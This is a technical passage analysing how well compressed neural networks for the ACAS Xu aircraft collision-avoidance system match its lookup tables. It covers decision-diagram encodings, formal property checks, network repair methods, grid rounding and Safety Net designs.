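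Boniol and colleagues built one diagram for each previous advisory. Each state takes 30 bits to encode and combines one of 10 values of τ, 41 distances, 39 directions, 39 headings and 12 values for each speed. They numbered the values with a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ by a single bit, because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. For the SR table, reordering the bits cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. They compared the diagrams with the tables at every state and found no differences.

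The compiled diagrams are 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, or about 12 MB in total, compared with 944 MB for each table. The total is far below the 120 MB target for older avionics. If ACAS Xu needed only the best advisory for each state, there would be little reason to use neural networks.

However, ACAS Xu also needs the costs, which the diagrams leave out. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams therefore can't handle encounters with several intruders, where ACAS Xu combines the costs from each one. They say the diagrams work correctly for a single intruder, but ACAS Xu needs the costs even then if its sensors are noisy.

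### How closely five networks match

For each previous advisory, Boniol and colleagues compared the advisories of the τ = 0 network with the table's. They reported the results separately for states where the table's advisory is COC and states where it is a turn.

| Network | Agreement where the table advises COC | Agreement where the table advises a turn |
|---|---|---|
| N1,1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
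| N2,1 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| N3,1 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| N4,1 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| N5,1 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

If 95% of states called for COC, N1,1 would agree with the table on 95.7% of all states, only slightly better than the program that always outputs COC. A single accuracy figure would not show that N1,1 gets more than 40% of the turns wrong.

The figures for turns are surprisingly low. Julian and colleagues' first, much larger network reproduced 90–94% of the turning advisories in its table. Smaller networks may be less accurate, but the group's simulations of its own small networks don't suggest errors on this scale.

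Part of the gap may come from how Boniol and colleagues made the comparison. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty on COC from the training data and added it back to the networks' outputs afterwards. If the public networks work the same way, a comparison that skipped this step would make them appear to choose COC too often. But the penalty applies only after a turn, so omitting it would not explain the worst result, which is for N1,1, where the previous advisory is COC.

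Boniol and colleagues also don't state whether they used only the table entries for τ = 0. If they used all ten values of τ, they mostly tested each network on encounters that other networks handle. They don't break down the errors either, so giving SL instead of WL counts the same as giving COC instead of WL, although only the second mistake leaves the aircraft flying straight.

### Which properties the tables satisfy

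To check a property, Boniol and colleagues built another diagram for its input region and looked there for states where the table's advisory violated the property. If they found none, the property held at every grid point in the region. These checks didn't use a neural-network verifier.

| Property | After COC | After WL | After WR | After SL | After SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
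| φ2 | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| φ3, φ4 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| φ5 | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| φ6 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| φ7 | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| φ8 | – | Holds | – | – | – |
| φ9, φ10 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Boniol and colleagues conclude that several properties proved on the networks do not hold for the tables. Only φ1 and φ2 fail within their original scope. φ5 and φ7 were written for networks whose previous advisory is COC. They hold in the COC table and fail only in the tables for other previous advisories. φ6, φ8, φ9 and φ10 also hold for the previous advisories they were written for.

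The paper doesn't list the values of τ used in each check, but Boniol and colleagues must have restricted them for at least some properties. φ7 forbids strong turns in every encounter, including those where φ5 requires a strong right turn. The COC table can satisfy both only if the two checks used different values of τ.

A check of this kind also succeeds automatically if the region contains no grid points. φ3 and φ4 cover only distances between 1500 and 1800 feet, and the tables have just 41 distance values. Boniol and colleagues don't report how many states each region contains, so the results for φ3 and φ4 may mean very little.

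They added an eleventh property, which requires COC when the intruder is at least 8,500 feet directly behind, flying in nearly the same direction and no faster than the ownship. All five tables satisfy it. This is an easy test because a slower aircraft behind another falls further back, although they describe this intruder as approaching.

### Checking φ1 and φ2 without scores

φ1 limits the size of the COC score, and φ2 is about which advisory has the highest score. The diagrams store only the best advisory, so they can't be used to check either property as written. Boniol and colleagues don't explain what they checked instead.

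The results for φ1 and φ2 are the same in every column. Since the two properties share an input region, this would happen if both had been checked as the same requirement, most likely "the advisory is COC". A failure would then show only that the table advises a turn somewhere in the region, which φ2 permits as long as COC isn't ranked last. The positive results for WL and WR would still show that φ2 holds, because an advisory ranked first can't also be ranked last.

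Boniol and colleagues say that all their counterexamples are genuine violations in the tables, which is some evidence against this reading. The tables contain costs, and if Boniol and colleagues looked those up, then COC does rank last in the tables at those states. But it seems more likely that they looked up only the advisory, because a genuine violation of φ1 would need a COC cost above 1500, which appears to be several times further from the average than any value in the networks' training table.

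The pattern of failures also does not fit the explanation given by the networks' developers, who attributed the φ2 violations to a bias towards further turns after a turn. In these tables, the requirement fails after COC and holds after a weak turn.

### A later version of the tables

The tables that Boniol and colleagues used are probably not the ones the networks learned from.

| | Julian and colleagues' table | Boniol and colleagues' tables |
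|---|---|---|
| States in total | 120 million | About 449 million |
| Values of τ | 9 | 10 |
| Total size | Just over 2 GB | About 4.7 GB |

Boniol and colleagues cite the ACAS Xu standard, which dates from December 2020, more than three years after the networks appeared. Julian and colleagues had already changed their table once during the compression work, because it too often issued a clear-of-conflict (COC) advisory in the middle of an encounter, followed by another turn advisory.

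Some of the disagreement on turns may therefore come from differences between two versions of the table. A network could reproduce its training table perfectly and still do badly in this comparison. The property results also describe the later tables, and may not apply to the one the networks were trained to copy.

### Whether repair moves a network towards the table

φ8 is the clearest case. The WL table satisfies it at every grid point in its region, so N2,9's violation looks like an error introduced by compression. The networks' developers reached the same conclusion in 2017, when they found that N2,9 disagreed with their own version of the table at the counterexample. Repairing φ8 should therefore bring the network closer to the table. This isn't guaranteed, because φ8 accepts both COC and WL, and a repaired network could choose the wrong one.

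The φ7 violation on N1,9 is probably an error too, since the COC table satisfies φ7. This evidence is weaker because it comes only from the later tables.

For φ2, the answer may depend on the previous advisory. The table below compares Bauer-Marquart and colleagues' 33 cases with the results from the diagrams.

| Previous advisory | Networks that violate φ2 | Repaired by SpecRepair | φ2 result for the lookup table |
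|---|---|---|---|
| WL | 9 | 7 | Holds |
| WR | 8 | 6 | Holds |
| SL | 8 | 8 | Fails |
| SR | 8 | 7 | Fails |

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues did not compare their repaired networks with any table, so what follows is inference. After WL and WR, the table satisfies φ2, so the 17 violations are probably network errors, and repair should improve the match in φ2's region. After SL and SR, the table reportedly violates φ2. If it does rank COC last at some states, a network that matched it there would violate φ2, and repair would move the network away from the table. This could affect up to 15 of SpecRepair's 28 successful repairs.

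If Boniol and colleagues checked only for a COC advisory, this conflict may not exist, because a network could advise the same turn as the table, rank COC fourth and satisfy φ2. The problem would then be in Ma and colleagues' ProRepair, which required COC to have the *lowest* score throughout φ2's region. The tables for SL and SR don't meet that requirement, so at least some of the 18 networks that ProRepair repaired for those two advisories would advise no turn where the table advises one.

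Either way, overall agreement would barely change, because φ2's region is so small. SpecRepair probably made most of its changes outside that region, where the properties can't be used to tell whether the original or the repaired network is closer to the table.

### Between the grid points

The lookup table has entries only at grid points, and the aircraft uses the nearest one. Marabou checks every input in a continuous region. A network can therefore match the table at every grid point and still violate a property between grid points, even if every table entry satisfies that property.

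Jia and Rinard round the network's inputs to the nearest grid point, which removes this gap and increases the running time by about 2%. They then check every grid point, and can do so with the same software that the aircraft would run, which avoids the mismatch between a verifier's arithmetic and the network's.

By Jia and Rinard's definition, the check for a region must cover every grid point to which some input in the region rounds, including points just outside it. For example, φ9 covers directions from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and their grid includes −0.157, −0.314 and −0.471. A direction of −0.395 is inside the region but rounds to −0.471, which is outside.

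Jia and Rinard checked 60 points for φ9, so they must have left out the direction −0.471. Their grid has two ownship speeds, three intruder speeds and one heading in the region, so including all three directions would make the total a multiple of 18, which 60 is not. The correct number is 90. The omission is easy to fix because checking their whole grid takes under a second. They report how long the checks took but not whether the networks satisfied φ9.

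The same problem affects the results from the diagrams. If the 39 directions are evenly spaced, an intruder direction of −2.37 radians is inside φ8's region but rounds to about −2.31, which is outside it. The table could give a forbidden advisory for that intruder even though every grid point inside the region complies.

Someone with access to the later tables could use rounding to check the original networks. Each combination of τ and previous advisory has about 9 million states. At the speed Jia and Rinard report for their small network, checking one network would take about four seconds and checking all 45 about three minutes. Jia and Rinard could not do this because the grid of speeds is not public.

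Rounding also removes the smoothness between grid points to which Julian and colleagues attributed the network's small safety advantage over the table.

### Safety Nets

Another option, called a Safety Net, is to keep the network and store the table's answer wherever the network might be wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) describes a 2021 version that divided the input space into boxes around the table's grid. A verifier tried to prove that the network's advisories in each box were consistent with the table. If the verifier could not prove this, the system stored the table entry for that box and used it during flight.

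With this design, an undecided result uses some storage but doesn't make the system less safe. The design also covers continuous inputs. However, the 2021 experiment was limited to τ = 0 and one fixed speed for each aircraft, and even that produced 304,000 boxes.

Christensen and colleagues used a simpler method on HorizontalCAS and on VerticalCAS, a similar open-source system that tells aircraft to climb or descend. They ran each network on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. During flight, the system rounds its inputs to the nearest grid point and looks for a stored correction before using the network. The corrected system matches the table at every grid point, but the guarantee covers inputs between grid points only because the system rounds them.

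| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| A plain list of every advisory, at one byte each | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The last row is calculated from the number of grid points, and it makes the compression look much less impressive. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the 4 GiB needed for a full ACAS X table, which is far larger than the HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS tables. They also trained the final networks to reproduce only the best advisory, not the costs. A plain list would give the same advisories in less space than either Safety Net. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VerticalCAS version to about 20 MiB, smaller than the list.

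A Safety Net for the real ACAS Xu would have to be much larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full system would have about 1.2 billion states per network. That estimate may be too high, since the tables that Boniol and colleagues describe have about 9 million states for each combination of τ and previous advisory.

A Safety Net reproduces the table's mistakes as well as its correct advisories, so it violates φ2 wherever the table does. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the table or the properties should take precedence. For φ2, the case for the table is stronger, because its designers calculated its costs from a model of whole encounters, while the paper that introduced φ2 judged the networks' violations acceptable.
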